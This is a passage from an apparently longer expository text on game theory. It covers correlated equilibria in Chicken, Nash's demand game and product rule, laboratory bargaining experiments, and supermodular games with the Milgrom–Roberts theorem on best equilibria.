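Σₜ p(a, t) × [uᵢ(a, t) − uᵢ(b, t)] ≥ 0.

A player who hears "a" and infers what the others have probably heard cannot expect to gain by playing b instead. Every Nash equilibrium and every public lottery over Nash equilibria meets this condition. The idea dates from 1974, when Aumann showed that some other rules can give both players higher payoffs.

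One such rule puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash. To see that it works, consider what Ann learns from each recommendation:

- If she hears "straight", she knows that Ben has heard "swerve". Obeying gives her 7 and swerving gives her 6.
- If she hears "swerve", Ben is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Obeying gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while going straight gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

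Ann therefore obeys in both cases, and so does Ben. Each expects a payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is higher than under either the coin toss or the mixed equilibrium. The rule works only if the instructions are secret, because Ann would go straight if she knew that Ben had also been told to swerve.

The mediator can do better still by having both drivers swerve more often. Let x be the probability that both hear "swerve" and y the probability of each outcome in which one driver gives way. Recommending a crash never helps, because moving that probability to the two equilibria raises payoffs and makes both recommendations easier to obey. So x + 2y = 1, and each driver expects 6x + 9y. A driver who hears "swerve" obeys if 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, so x can be at most 2y. The best symmetric rule therefore has x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, and each driver expects 5.25. A driver who hears "swerve" then believes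 that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and is indifferent between swerving and going straight. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, give a general formula for Chicken that yields the same probabilities.

This solution is fair, but it gives each driver less than the 6 they would get if both could be trusted to swerve. Like the coin toss in the concert game, it doesn't make either pure equilibrium best for both drivers, since Ann would still prefer the one that gives her 7. No correlated equilibrium is best for both drivers either, because the correlated equilibria include the two pure ones, and each of those gives a different driver the highest payoff in the table.

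In other games a correlated equilibrium can be better for both players than every Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray describe an example from 1974 that adds a third strategy for each player to these payoffs. Chicken's two pure equilibria are then no longer equilibria, and a new pure equilibrium gives each player 4. The better of two mixed equilibria gives each player 14/3. The rule with probabilities of 1/3 is still a correlated equilibrium and gives each player 5.

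### Doing without a mediator

Aumann argued that correlated equilibrium does not require a mediator. Suppose the players start from the same probabilities about everything relevant, including what each of them will do, and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that each player maximizes their expected payoff, the resulting pattern of play must be a correlated equilibrium. The argument relies heavily on the shared starting probabilities. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, recount the economist Faruk Gul's objection that it is hard to justify assuming shared probabilities unless we can say how the players came to share them.

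Without a mediator, two players who talk and understand every message can achieve only lotteries over Nash equilibria, because each knows everything the other has heard. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume 2025) shows that failing to understand some messages can help. In its example, a physician sends one of two medical terms and a lawyer simultaneously sends one of two legal terms. Each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3. The pair of terms works like a coin toss that decides who should go straight, and a player who doesn't understand the other's term swerves. Both therefore swerve when the player chosen to go straight doesn't understand, which happens a third of the time. Each of the two equilibria also occurs a third of the time, so the players reproduce the rule with probabilities of 1/3 on their own.

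### When correlation improves on a mixed equilibrium

Correlation can give both players more in Chicken, but not in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as matching pennies. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) found in *Extreme Equilibria* that in almost every finite game, if three or more players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. "Almost every" leaves out games whose payoffs happen to satisfy particular equations exactly.

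The third player matters because it makes the outcomes outnumber the obedience conditions. If n players have two strategies each, there are 2ⁿ outcomes and 2n obedience conditions, one for each recommendation to each player. Two players have four outcomes and four conditions, while three players have eight outcomes and six conditions. With three players, some probability can therefore be shifted between outcomes, in either direction, without giving anyone a reason to disobey. One of the two directions raises the total payoff, unless the shift leaves it unchanged.

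The better correlated equilibrium in the theorem may be another Nash equilibrium, perhaps a pure one, and its higher total payoff can leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues need more players to randomize to guarantee an improvement for everyone, although the number required grows only with the logarithm of the total number of players. There is no comparable general result for two players, so we have to examine each game individually. In Rudov and colleagues' version of Chicken, the rule with probabilities of 1/3 raises the total payoff from 4 in the mixed equilibrium to 16/3.

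### Do people follow the recommendations?

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested private recommendations in a version of Chicken. If both players yielded, each got 39. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48, and if neither did, each got 3. With probability 1/4, the recommendation was for both players to yield, and each pure equilibrium was recommended with probability 3/8. If both players always followed the recommendations, each would earn about 31 on average, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well above the mixed-equilibrium level, but less than they would have earned by always following them.

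Subjects might have disobeyed recommendations because they disliked unequal payoffs or because they didn't trust the other player to obey. Cason and Sharma separated these explanations by matching subjects with robots that always followed recommendations. Subjects then played the correlated equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Payoffs between people were as unequal in that case as before, which suggests that subjects had disobeyed because of distrust.

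Duffy and Feltovich asked whether people follow recommendations out of self-interest or simply because they were given them. Their 192 subjects played 40 rounds of Chicken against changing opponents and received recommendations in half of the rounds. Players got 7 each if both swerved and 0 each if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Each subject faced one of four rules for generating the recommendations. The table compares how often subjects followed the recommendations with how often their choices would have matched them if they had ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

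| Mediator's rule | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Followed by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on each pure equilibrium | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| 1/3 on each outcome except the crash | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| 2/5 on each pure equilibrium, 1/5 on the crash | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| 4/5 on both swerving, 1/10 on each pure equilibrium | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | 5.39 |

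The last of the four rules would give the highest payoffs if everyone obeyed it, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. A player told to swerve can be almost sure that the other was told the same, and so does better by going straight. Subjects learned to ignore this rule, which suggests that they didn't obey rules merely to please the experimenters.

Subjects followed the rule that sometimes recommends a crash little more often than chance would predict. This is harder to explain, because the rule is a correlated equilibrium, although Forges and Ray describe it as though it were not. No player can expect to gain by disobeying it. A player told to go straight expects 6 from obeying and about 5.67 from swerving, and a player told to swerve knows that the other will go straight. Being a correlated equilibrium seems to be necessary for a rule to have much influence, but not sufficient. Duffy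 and Feltovich conclude that the rule must also offer more than the available Nash equilibria.

The rule with probabilities of 1/3 should have added almost a full point to the mixed equilibrium's payoff of 5.4, but subjects earned about the same as they did without recommendations. Payoffs did not differ statistically significantly between the four rules. Even when each player obeys 73% of the time, both players obey only about half of the time, and one player's disobedience can turn a peaceful outcome into a crash.

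Later work found that people also obey some recommendations more readily than others. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs for which a public coin toss and the private rule with probabilities of 1/3 gave the same expected payoff. Subjects followed the coin 78% of the time and the private rule 72% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the private rule, they obeyed 75% of recommendations to yield but 65% of recommendations to be aggressive, although disobeying either would have lowered a player's expected payoff by the same amount if the other player obeyed. This may be because some players were aiming for the outcome in which both yield.

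Friedman, Rabanal and Rud (2022) removed the mediator and let subjects adjust to each other's play. When subjects had little information about the others, their average behaviour was roughly consistent with correlated equilibrium but also consistent with Nash equilibrium, so the results in Chicken do not distinguish the two. In some other treatments, collusion was widespread.

### Moving first

Recommendations treat the drivers alike, but one driver can also try to force the equilibrium that he or she prefers. Suppose Ann chooses first and Ben sees her choice. If she goes straight, Ben's best reply is to swerve, which gives him 2 instead of 0. If she swerves, his best reply is to go straight, which gives him 7 instead of 6. Ann therefore goes straight, because she gets 7 that way and only 2 if she swerves.

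Ben could threaten to go straight whatever Ann does. If she believed him, she would swerve, and neither would gain by deviating, so these strategies are still a Nash equilibrium of the game in which Ann moves first. But once Ann has gone straight, carrying out the threat would leave Ben 2 worse off than swerving. The case for Ann's favourite equilibrium depends on her doubting that he would do it.

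Ann doesn't need to move first if she can visibly give up the option of swerving, for example by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. This works only if she cannot undo it and Ben notices in time. Ben has a reason to prevent it, or to avoid noticing, because his payoff is 2 if he gives way and 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium. In the concert game, by contrast, following the other player's lead gives a higher payoff than the mixed equilibrium.

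If both drivers can commit, the original problem returns. Suppose each decides, at the same time, whether to throw away the wheel, and they play the mixed equilibrium if neither does. A driver who expects the other to keep the wheel prefers to throw it away, because 7 is more than the 14/3 expected from the mixed equilibrium. A driver who expects the other to throw it away prefers to keep it, because 2 is more than 0. Choosing whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, with two pure equilibria, neither of which is best for both drivers. Commitment selects an equilibrium only if something else has already determined who can commit.

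### Conventions based on roles

A difference in the players' roles can decide who gives way, even if the difference has nothing to do with the payoffs. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this in the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove retreats from a Hawk. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. Two Doves each get half of the resource on average. If C is larger than V, this is a form of Chicken, because an animal does best by playing Dove against a Hawk and Hawk against a Dove.

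If the animals cannot tell their roles apart, a population settles at the mixed equilibrium, in which an animal acts as a Hawk with probability V/C. Now suppose that the animal that arrived first is the owner, the other is the intruder, and each animal is the owner half the time. An animal can then follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder", which biologists call Bourgeois. The payoffs below come from substituting V = 4 and C = 8 into the formulas on a University of Maryland lecture slide.

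| Animal's strategy | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In a population that follows Bourgeois, each animal gets 2 on average, while a single Hawk or Dove gets only 1. The convention is therefore stable, and better than the mixed equilibrium, which gives each animal 1 on average. Ownership works like a public coin toss, since both animals can see which of them is the owner and use that to determine which one retreats.

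The opposite convention, in which the owner retreats, is just as stable in this simple model. Either convention works as long as both animals recognize the same difference between them, so the payoffs alone don't explain why owners should keep what they have. A stable convention can also leave both players worse off than the mixed equilibrium. If Ann and Ben give the right of way to whoever is driving uphill, and each drives uphill half of the time, they average 4.5 each, compared with 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Neither could gain by ignoring the convention alone, because that would mean either crashing or giving up the right of way.

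*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment that supports the idea that roles matter. People played a Hawk–Dove game in continuous time, earning money throughout each 120-second period. When the experimenters matched players within a single population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When they matched the same players across two populations, with the same payoffs, play moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one side was aggressive and the other gave way. Duffy and Feltovich saw a weaker version of this in the rounds without recommendations. Overall play was close to the mixed equilibrium, but nine of the 16 sessions leaned towards a pure equilibrium. The first player tended to give way in six of them, and the second player in the other three.

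## Dividing a sum of money: many equilibria, none best for both

The players disagree about two pure equilibria in the concert game and in Chicken, but they can disagree about infinitely many when they divide a sum of money. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) introduced what economists now call the Nash demand game. Ann and Ben each claim part of $100 without knowing the other's claim. If the claims total $100 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

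Suppose Ann claims $60 and Ben claims $40. If Ann claims less, she gets less, and if she claims more, the total exceeds $100 and she gets nothing. The same is true for Ben, so the claims form an equilibrium. The argument works for any two claims that add up to $100. These equilibria are strict except when one player claims everything, because the other then gets nothing whatever he or she claims.

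Every exact division is also efficient, because no money is left over to help one player without hurting the other. Moving from 60–40 to 50–50 gives Ben $10 more and Ann $10 less. Each player's favourite equilibrium gives that player all $100, so no equilibrium is best for both. Even if the players could claim only whole dollars, there would still be 101 exact divisions.

In one more pure equilibrium, both players claim the full $100 and get nothing. Neither can gain by claiming less, because the other has left nothing to claim. Every exact division dominates this equilibrium, but none dominates another. Discarding dominated equilibria therefore removes only this one and leaves the whole continuum of exact divisions.

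### Blurring the limit

Nash wanted to "escape from this troublesome non–uniqueness" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). He made the limit slightly uncertain, found the equilibria of the altered game, and checked what they approached as the uncertainty shrank.

Suppose claims totalling up to $100 always succeed and claims totalling $110 or more always fail. In between, a total d dollars over $100 succeeds with probability 1 − (d/10)². The first few cents above $100 carry almost no risk, so each player wants to claim a little more, and a total of exactly $100 is no longer an equilibrium.

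How much more a player claims depends on what they stand to lose. If the claims are near 60–40, another dollar is worth the same to both players and adds the same risk of failure, but failure would cost Ann about $60 and Ben only about $40. Ben is therefore more willing than Ann to raise his claim. Their incentives balance only when their claims are equal, at about $50.49 each, which leaves about a 1% chance that they get nothing. If the uncertain range is $1 wide instead of $10, each claims about $50.005. As the range shrinks to nothing, the claims approach $50 each.

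The same reasoning applies when the players value money differently. Let u(x) be Ann's utility from x dollars and v(y) Ben's utility from y dollars, with zero utility for getting nothing, and let p be the probability that the claims succeed. Ann chooses x to maximize u(x) × p(x + y), and Ben does the same with v(y). At an equilibrium in the uncertain range,

u′(x)/u(x) = −p′(x + y)/p(x + y) = v′(y)/v(y).

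The first and last terms are the proportional increases in Ann's and Ben's utilities from one more dollar, and the middle term is the proportional increase in risk. As the range shrinks, x + y approaches 100. Equality of the first and last terms is then the condition for maximizing u(x) × v(100 − x), so the surviving division maximizes the product of the players' gains.

One kind of bad equilibrium remains after the blurring. If players may claim more than the whole sum, both can claim so much that neither could succeed by changing only their own claim. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues exclude these equilibria when they state Nash's result in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993).

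### An example of the product rule

Suppose Ann's utility is the amount of money she gets and Ben's is the square root of the amount he gets. This makes Ben risk-averse. He values a sure $25 as highly as an even chance of $100 or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. If Ann gets x dollars, the product of their utilities is x × √(100 − x), which is largest when x = 2(100 − x), so Ann gets about $66.70 and Ben about $33.30. At an equal split, one more dollar would raise Ann's utility by 2% but Ben's by only about 1%, so Ann would risk more to get it. At 66.7–33.3, one more dollar would raise either player's utility by about 1.5%.

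Measuring Ben's utility in different units doesn't change this result, since doubling v doubles the product at every division. But the units would affect which division has the largest sum of utilities, as they did in the lunch game.

The product rule also agrees with risk dominance when the players consider only two exact divisions. Take 50–50 and 60–40, with utility equal to money. At 50–50, Ann would lose $50 by claiming $60 instead, and Ben would lose $10 by claiming $40, so the product of their losses is 500. At 60–40, Ann would lose $10 by claiming $50, and Ben would lose $40 by claiming $50, so the product is 400. The equal split therefore risk-dominates, and its product of gains is also larger, 2,500 against 2,400. Algebra shows that the two criteria agree for any two such divisions and any utilities.

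Nash also derived the product rule separately, as the only rule that meets four requirements he thought a reasonable solution should satisfy. Roth and Malouf (1982) list them in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. The solution must be efficient, treat the players alike if their positions are identical, and not depend on the units of utility. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it must still be chosen.

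The selected division is still not best for both players. Ben would prefer the equal split to $33.30, even though Nash's argument gives him a reason to expect the smaller share.

### How much depends on the kind of blur

Luce and Raiffa called Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but said "we fail to see why it is relevant". The players in the original game know the limit exactly, so it is unclear why they should act as if they did not.

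The form of the uncertainty matters too. Suppose the probability of success falls in a straight line from 1 when the demands total $100 to 0 when they total $110. Demanding one dollar more then adds a 10% risk of failure, which is too much for a player who has more than $10 at stake. Every exact division that gives each player at least $10 is therefore still an equilibrium, and narrowing the range leaves more such equilibria. Nash's division is special because it remains an equilibrium under all uncertainty of the kind he considered, while the others do so only in some cases.

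Even this depends on treating the players alike. Duman and Trockel changed the blur so that the same excess over the limit reduces the two players' chances by different amounts. They proved that the same method can then single out any exact division that gives both players something. If utility equals money, for example, a suitable choice of weights selects 70–30. Nash met a similar problem in a later model of cooperation. In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, he remarks that he had to give the two players equal uncertainty to get "desirable results", and suggests that this could be justified as "impartial". The argument shows what follows from impartiality, but any reason for being impartial has to come from elsewhere.

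Risk can come from more natural sources than doubt about how much money there is to divide. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is again an equal split, though a player who is more averse to risk than the other gets less.

### Conventions upset by mistakes

The economist Peyton Young reached the product rule without assuming that players reason about an uncertain limit. In *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), he considered two large populations, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs to play the demand game. Each player looks at a random sample of recent claims by the other side and makes the claim that does best against them. Occasionally, a player makes an arbitrary claim instead.

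If one side has been claiming $60 and the other $40 for long enough, each claim is the best reply to the other, so both continue. Any exact division that gives both sides something can become a convention this way. Only a run of mistakes can end a convention, and some take fewer mistakes than others.

Suppose Ann belongs to the side that gets $60, and some people on Ben's side mistakenly claim $41. If these claims make up a fraction f of Ann's sample, she expects $60(1 − f) from claiming $60 and is certain of $59 from claiming $59, so she lowers her claim once f exceeds 1/60. If people on Ann's side mistakenly claim $61 instead, Ben gives up a dollar only once such claims exceed 1/40 of his sample. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to move the convention towards an equal split than away from it. At 50–50, the threshold is 1/50 for both sides. In the long run, when mistakes are very rare,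 the populations spend almost all their time at or near the equal split.

If Ben's side has square-root utility, its threshold is about 1/(2y), where y is its share. This equals Ann's threshold of 1/x when x = 2y, which gives 66.7–33.3 again. Nash and Young make the same prediction because both compare the fraction of its utility that each side would lose by giving up a dollar.

The better-informed side can get a larger share. If Ann's side looks at twice as many past claims as Ben's, it takes twice as many mistakes to fill the same fraction of its sample. Ann's side then ends up with two thirds of the sum if utility equals money. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds players who expect others to reply to recent claims, and who reply to that expected reply. These players sometimes have an advantage, but the product rule still describes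 the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed.

Young's players need to know very little, but his prediction applies to the very long run. A 60–40 convention can persist until enough mistakes happen to coincide, and an observer would have to know its history to predict it.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Early experiments cast doubt on the product rule. Roth and Malouf describe one from 1975 in which Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs to divide 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the product rule gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead agreed to give 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

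A defender of the rule could reply that utility may not be proportional to money. To answer this, Roth and Malouf ran a 1979 experiment in which players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize, and players who failed to agree got nothing. Since each player could only win the prize or get nothing, attitudes to risk did not matter, and the number of tickets could serve as the player's utility. The product rule therefore predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

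Players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, exchanging offers and typed messages. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. On average, the player with the smaller prize got 2.5 fewer tickets than the other when each player knew only their own prize, and 34.6 more when both knew both prizes. Equal expected winnings would have required a 75–25 split in that player's favor, a gap of 50 tickets. Roth's *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986) reports that agreements in games like this clustered at the equal division of tickets and at the division that equalized expected winnings.

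Players who don't know each other's prizes may divide the tickets equally because they split evenly whatever they can both see. A later experiment by Roth and Malouf suggests this explanation, which is simpler than the product rule. In some of its games, each chip given to one player meant two fewer for the other, and the split under the product rule was 75 chips to 37.5. Players who didn't know the value of each other's chips mostly agreed on 50 each.

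A player who knows the other's prize can also say more, so the extra information may have changed the game by adding strategies. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth. They could make any argument about unequal chip prizes that players could make about unequal dollar prizes, so the strategies were equivalent. But information about chips had no noticeable effect, and players again divided the tickets about equally.

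Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then asked whose information mattered. One player had a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5, so they would have equal expected winnings if the $20 player took 20 tickets and the $5 player took 80. For half of the pairs, it was common knowledge who knew what, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. The table combines the agreements Roth describes with the disagreement rates from the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*. Each division lists the $20 player's tickets first.

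| Who knew both prizes | Agreements clustered at | Disagreements with common knowledge | Disagreements without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50–50 and 20–80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 50–50 and 20–80 | 17% | 26% |

Agreements clustered around the 20–80 division only if the $5 player knew both prizes. Players most often failed to agree when the $5 player knew both prizes but couldn't tell whether the $20 player did. In that case, as Roth points out, a $20 player who honestly doubted that the other's prize was so small might have seemed to be bluffing. Without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but they reached agreement less often, and the two effects cancelled out.

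We would expect some disagreement if players hesitate between two equilibria. Suppose each player either insists on the division that is better for them or settles for the other. In the mixed equilibrium, the $20 player insists on 50 tickets with probability 3/8 and the $5 player insists on 80 with probability 3/5, so they fail to agree 22.5% of the time. When both players knew both prizes, the observed disagreement rates were 17% and 26%. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes a similar explanation by Roth, but adds that a later, more comprehensive experiment provided evidence against it.

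### Expectations as the missing information

These results contradict any theory that predicts a division from the payoffs and strategies alone. Such a theory must make the same prediction for dollar prizes and chip prizes when they create equivalent games, but the players treated the two differently. The results are still consistent with players reaching an equilibrium, because 50–50 and 20–80 are both equilibria of the demand game. Knowledge of the prizes seems to have affected which division each player expected the other to accept.

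Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested this by changing the players' expectations while leaving the game the same. The prizes were $40 and $10, and everyone could see what each offer was worth to both players. Each person played 25 games. In two of the three groups, players, without knowing it, played a computer for the first 15 games. It steered one group towards 20–80 and the other towards 50–50. The players then faced each other for the last ten games, and could see how their opponents had behaved in games 11 to 15.

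When they reached agreement in those ten games, the $40 players got an average of 27.3 tickets in the 20–80 group and 49.7 in the 50–50 group. In the third group, which never played against the computer, they got 43.2. The differences did not appear to shrink over the ten games. The averages are not precise, because each group had only ten people. But all three groups played the same game, and a theory based only on its structure would predict that their results converge.

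Expectations were less durable when players were unsure of the limit. Binmore and colleagues had 16 groups of 12 people play a demand game of this kind, after ten practice games against a computer that steered each group towards one of four divisions. The possible payoffs were asymmetric, so the product rule gave the players 8.4 and 2.9 lottery tickets, while an equal division gave them 4.1 each. The practice games could induce all four divisions at first. But over the next 40 games, groups that started at the equal division, or at the one with the largest total, moved away from it towards a small set of exact equilibria around the product rule's division. The median player responded to differences worth a fraction of a cent.

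The two experiments suggest that history can sustain an equilibrium division but does not easily sustain any other. Nash's blur predicts behaviour when the limit really is blurred and players have time to learn. It doesn't follow that players will act as if the limit were blurred when it is exact.

### Playing for more than money

Defenders of the product rule can also reply that treating lottery tickets as utilities assumes each player cares only about their own chance of winning. If players also care about how their expected winnings compare with the other player's, telling them the prizes changes their payoffs, and the rule was applied to the wrong game. This would explain why telling players the prizes mattered when the prizes were in dollars but not when they were in chips of unknown value.

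A strong enough concern for equality could create an equilibrium that is best for both players. In the $100 game, moving from 50–50 to 51–49 gives Ann $1 more and puts her $2 ahead. If each dollar of her lead bothers her more than losing 50 cents would, she prefers the equal split, and if Ben feels the same way, it is the best equilibrium for both. But the players with the $20 prize in Roth and Murnighan's experiment don't appear to have felt this way. Many held out for 50 tickets, which gave them expected winnings of $10 and the other player $2.50.

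Crawford also argues that the players were not simply trying to be fair. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment but still settled for 50–50. This is good evidence against a general wish to be fair, though the $5 players may still have resented unequal winnings when they knew about them.

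A fixed taste for fairness explains Roth and Schoumaker's results less easily, because the groups knew the same things about the prizes but settled on different divisions. The taste would have to change with experience, and there is some evidence that it does. Isoni and colleagues point out that precedents may affect players' views of what is right as well as their expectations. When Binmore and colleagues asked people after the last game what division would be fair, the median answer was close to what their own group had ended up claiming.

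## Adopting a common technology: when a best equilibrium is guaranteed

The players in the last three games disagree about which equilibrium is best, but in other games the payoff structure rules out such disagreement.

Suppose three firms each decide whether to adopt a new communication standard. A firm that adopts pays 3 and gains 2 for each other firm that adopts, so with k other adopters it earns 2k − 3. A firm that doesn't adopt earns 0. An adopter therefore earns −3, −1 or 1 when zero, one or two other firms adopt, so a firm wants to adopt only if both of the others do.

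The game has two pure equilibria, both strict. If all three firms adopt, each earns 1 and would drop to 0 by leaving. If none adopts, each earns 0 and would earn −3 by adopting alone. With one or two adopters, any adopter would rather leave, so neither case is an equilibrium. Every firm earns more when all adopt than when none does, so full adoption is the best equilibrium for every firm.

Now suppose the old technology serves firm 3 well but becomes less useful as other firms abandon it. If k other firms adopt the new one, firm 3 earns 3 − k if it adopts and 6 − 4k if it doesn't. Firms 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as before.

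| Other adopters | Firm 1 or 2 adopts | Firm 1 or 2 doesn't | Firm 3 adopts | Firm 3 doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

"All" and "none" are still the only pure equilibria, and both are still strict. The payoffs are (1, 1, 1) if all adopt and (0, 0, 6) if none does. Firms 1 and 2 prefer "all" and firm 3 prefers "none", so neither equilibrium is best for every firm. Firm 3 still has more reason to adopt when the others do, but it is better off when they don't adopt.

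### Strategic complements and the two extreme equilibria

The two versions of the game have strategic complements in common, meaning that higher choices by others make a higher choice of one's own more worthwhile. To state this exactly, we need to say which choices count as higher, and here adopting is higher than not adopting. Write uᵢ(a, t) for player i's payoff from strategy a when the others choose t. The payoffs have *increasing differences* if, for any strategy a higher than b, the gain

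uᵢ(a, t) − uᵢ(b, t)

never falls when other players move up. For firms 1 and 2, the gain from adopting is −3, −1 or 1, depending on the number of other adopters. For firm 3 in the second version it is −3, 0 or 3. Both sequences rise.

The two versions differ in their spillovers. A player receives positive spillovers if higher choices by others never lower that player's payoff, whatever the player chooses. Firms 1 and 2 receive positive spillovers in both versions. In the second version, firm 3 receives negative spillovers, because its payoff decreases from top to bottom in both of its columns in the table.

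A finite game in which each player's strategies are ranked in a single order from low to high is supermodular if every player has increasing differences. Donald Topkis introduced these games in 1979. The general definition also covers infinite strategy sets, with conditions that serve the same purpose as compactness and continuity. It allows strategies with several components, such as a price and an advertising budget, if raising one component never makes raising another less worthwhile.

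Every supermodular game has a smallest and a largest pure equilibrium. We can find the smallest by starting with everyone at their lowest strategy and repeatedly letting each player switch to their lowest best reply. Nobody can move down in the first round, so each player then faces choices by the others that are at least as high as before. By increasing differences, nobody's lowest best reply falls. The same argument applies in every later round, so choices never fall, and in a finite game they eventually stop changing at an equilibrium. They never rise above any other equilibrium z, because as long as everyone is at or below z, their lowest best replies are too. Similarly, we can find the largest equilibrium by starting with everyone at their highest strategy and letting players switch to their highest best replies.

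In the first version of the three-firm game, the climb stops immediately at "none" and the descent stops immediately at "all". A government can start the climb by subsidizing adoption, for example by paying 4 to firm 1 and 2 to firm 2. Firm 1 now earns 1 by adopting alone, so it adopts. Once firm 1 has adopted, firm 2 earns 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 by adopting, so it adopts too. With two other adopters, firm 3 earns 1 by adopting without any subsidy, so it also adopts. The climb and the descent now both end at "all", so "all" is the only remaining equilibrium.

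Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that every strategy players use in a mixed or correlated equilibrium also lies between the same two equilibria. If a strategy is too high to be worthwhile even when everyone else plays their highest strategy, it is never worthwhile, and players can rule it out. They can then rule out whatever is too high once those strategies are gone, and so on down to the largest equilibrium. The same reasoning from the bottom leads up to the smallest. Players who learn from each other's past behaviour, in any of a wide range of ways, also eventually choose strategies between the two. In the game without subsidies, these bounds exclude nothing because the two equilibria are the highest and lowest choices available.

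### The theorem on best equilibria

Milgrom and Roberts also proved a result about which players prefer which equilibrium when a supermodular game has two equilibria, y and z, and every player's strategy in y is at least as high as in z.

- If player i's payoff from i's own *lowest* strategy never falls as the others move up, then uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(z).
- If player i's payoff from i's own *highest* strategy never rises as the others move up, then uᵢ(y) ≤ uᵢ(z).

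To prove the first part, write 0 for player i's lowest strategy, and y₋ᵢ and z₋ᵢ for what the others choose in the two equilibria. By increasing differences, player i gains at least as much from choosing zᵢ instead of 0 when the others choose y₋ᵢ as when they choose z₋ᵢ. Rearranging that inequality gives

uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(0, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, z₋ᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the last step is the assumption about the lowest strategy. Since yᵢ is a best reply to y₋ᵢ, it follows that

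uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(z).

The second part has the same proof turned upside down.

In a supermodular game, a player who receives positive spillovers at the lowest strategy receives them at every strategy, because the first inequality holds for any strategy in place of zᵢ. The condition on the lowest strategy is therefore equivalent to positive spillovers, but it is easier to check. It holds in the original three-firm game because a firm that doesn't adopt earns 0 whatever the others do.

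If the first condition holds for every player, the largest equilibrium is best for everyone, because it lies above all the others, and if the second does, the smallest is best. In some models of bank runs, for example, each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw and leaves less money for them, so they all prefer the equilibrium with the fewest withdrawals.

If the first condition holds for some players and the second for the rest, the largest equilibrium is best for the first group and the smallest is worst, and the reverse is true for the second group. This happens in the second version of the three-firm game, because firm 3's payoff from adopting falls from 3 to 1 as the others adopt. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same conflict in models of technology adoption, between users the old technology served badly and users it served well.

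Even when one equilibrium is best for every player, players may disagree about the others. Suppose four firms form two separate pairs, and a firm earns 1 from adopting if its partner adopts, −1 from adopting alone and 0 from not adopting. The equilibrium in which both pairs adopt is best for everyone. But there are also two equilibria in which only one pair adopts, and each pair prefers the one in which it adopts. The theorem doesn't rank these two because different firms adopt in each.

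An equilibrium that is best for every player also isn't necessarily best for people outside the game. Firms that sell similar products often have more reason to raise their prices when competitors raise theirs, and each benefits if the others charge more. If such a market has several equilibria, all the firms prefer the one with the highest prices, but their customers presumably don't. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), a survey of the field, reports evidence that large manufacturers in Belgium respond to each other's prices in this way, while small ones do not.

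### Two firms choosing how much to produce

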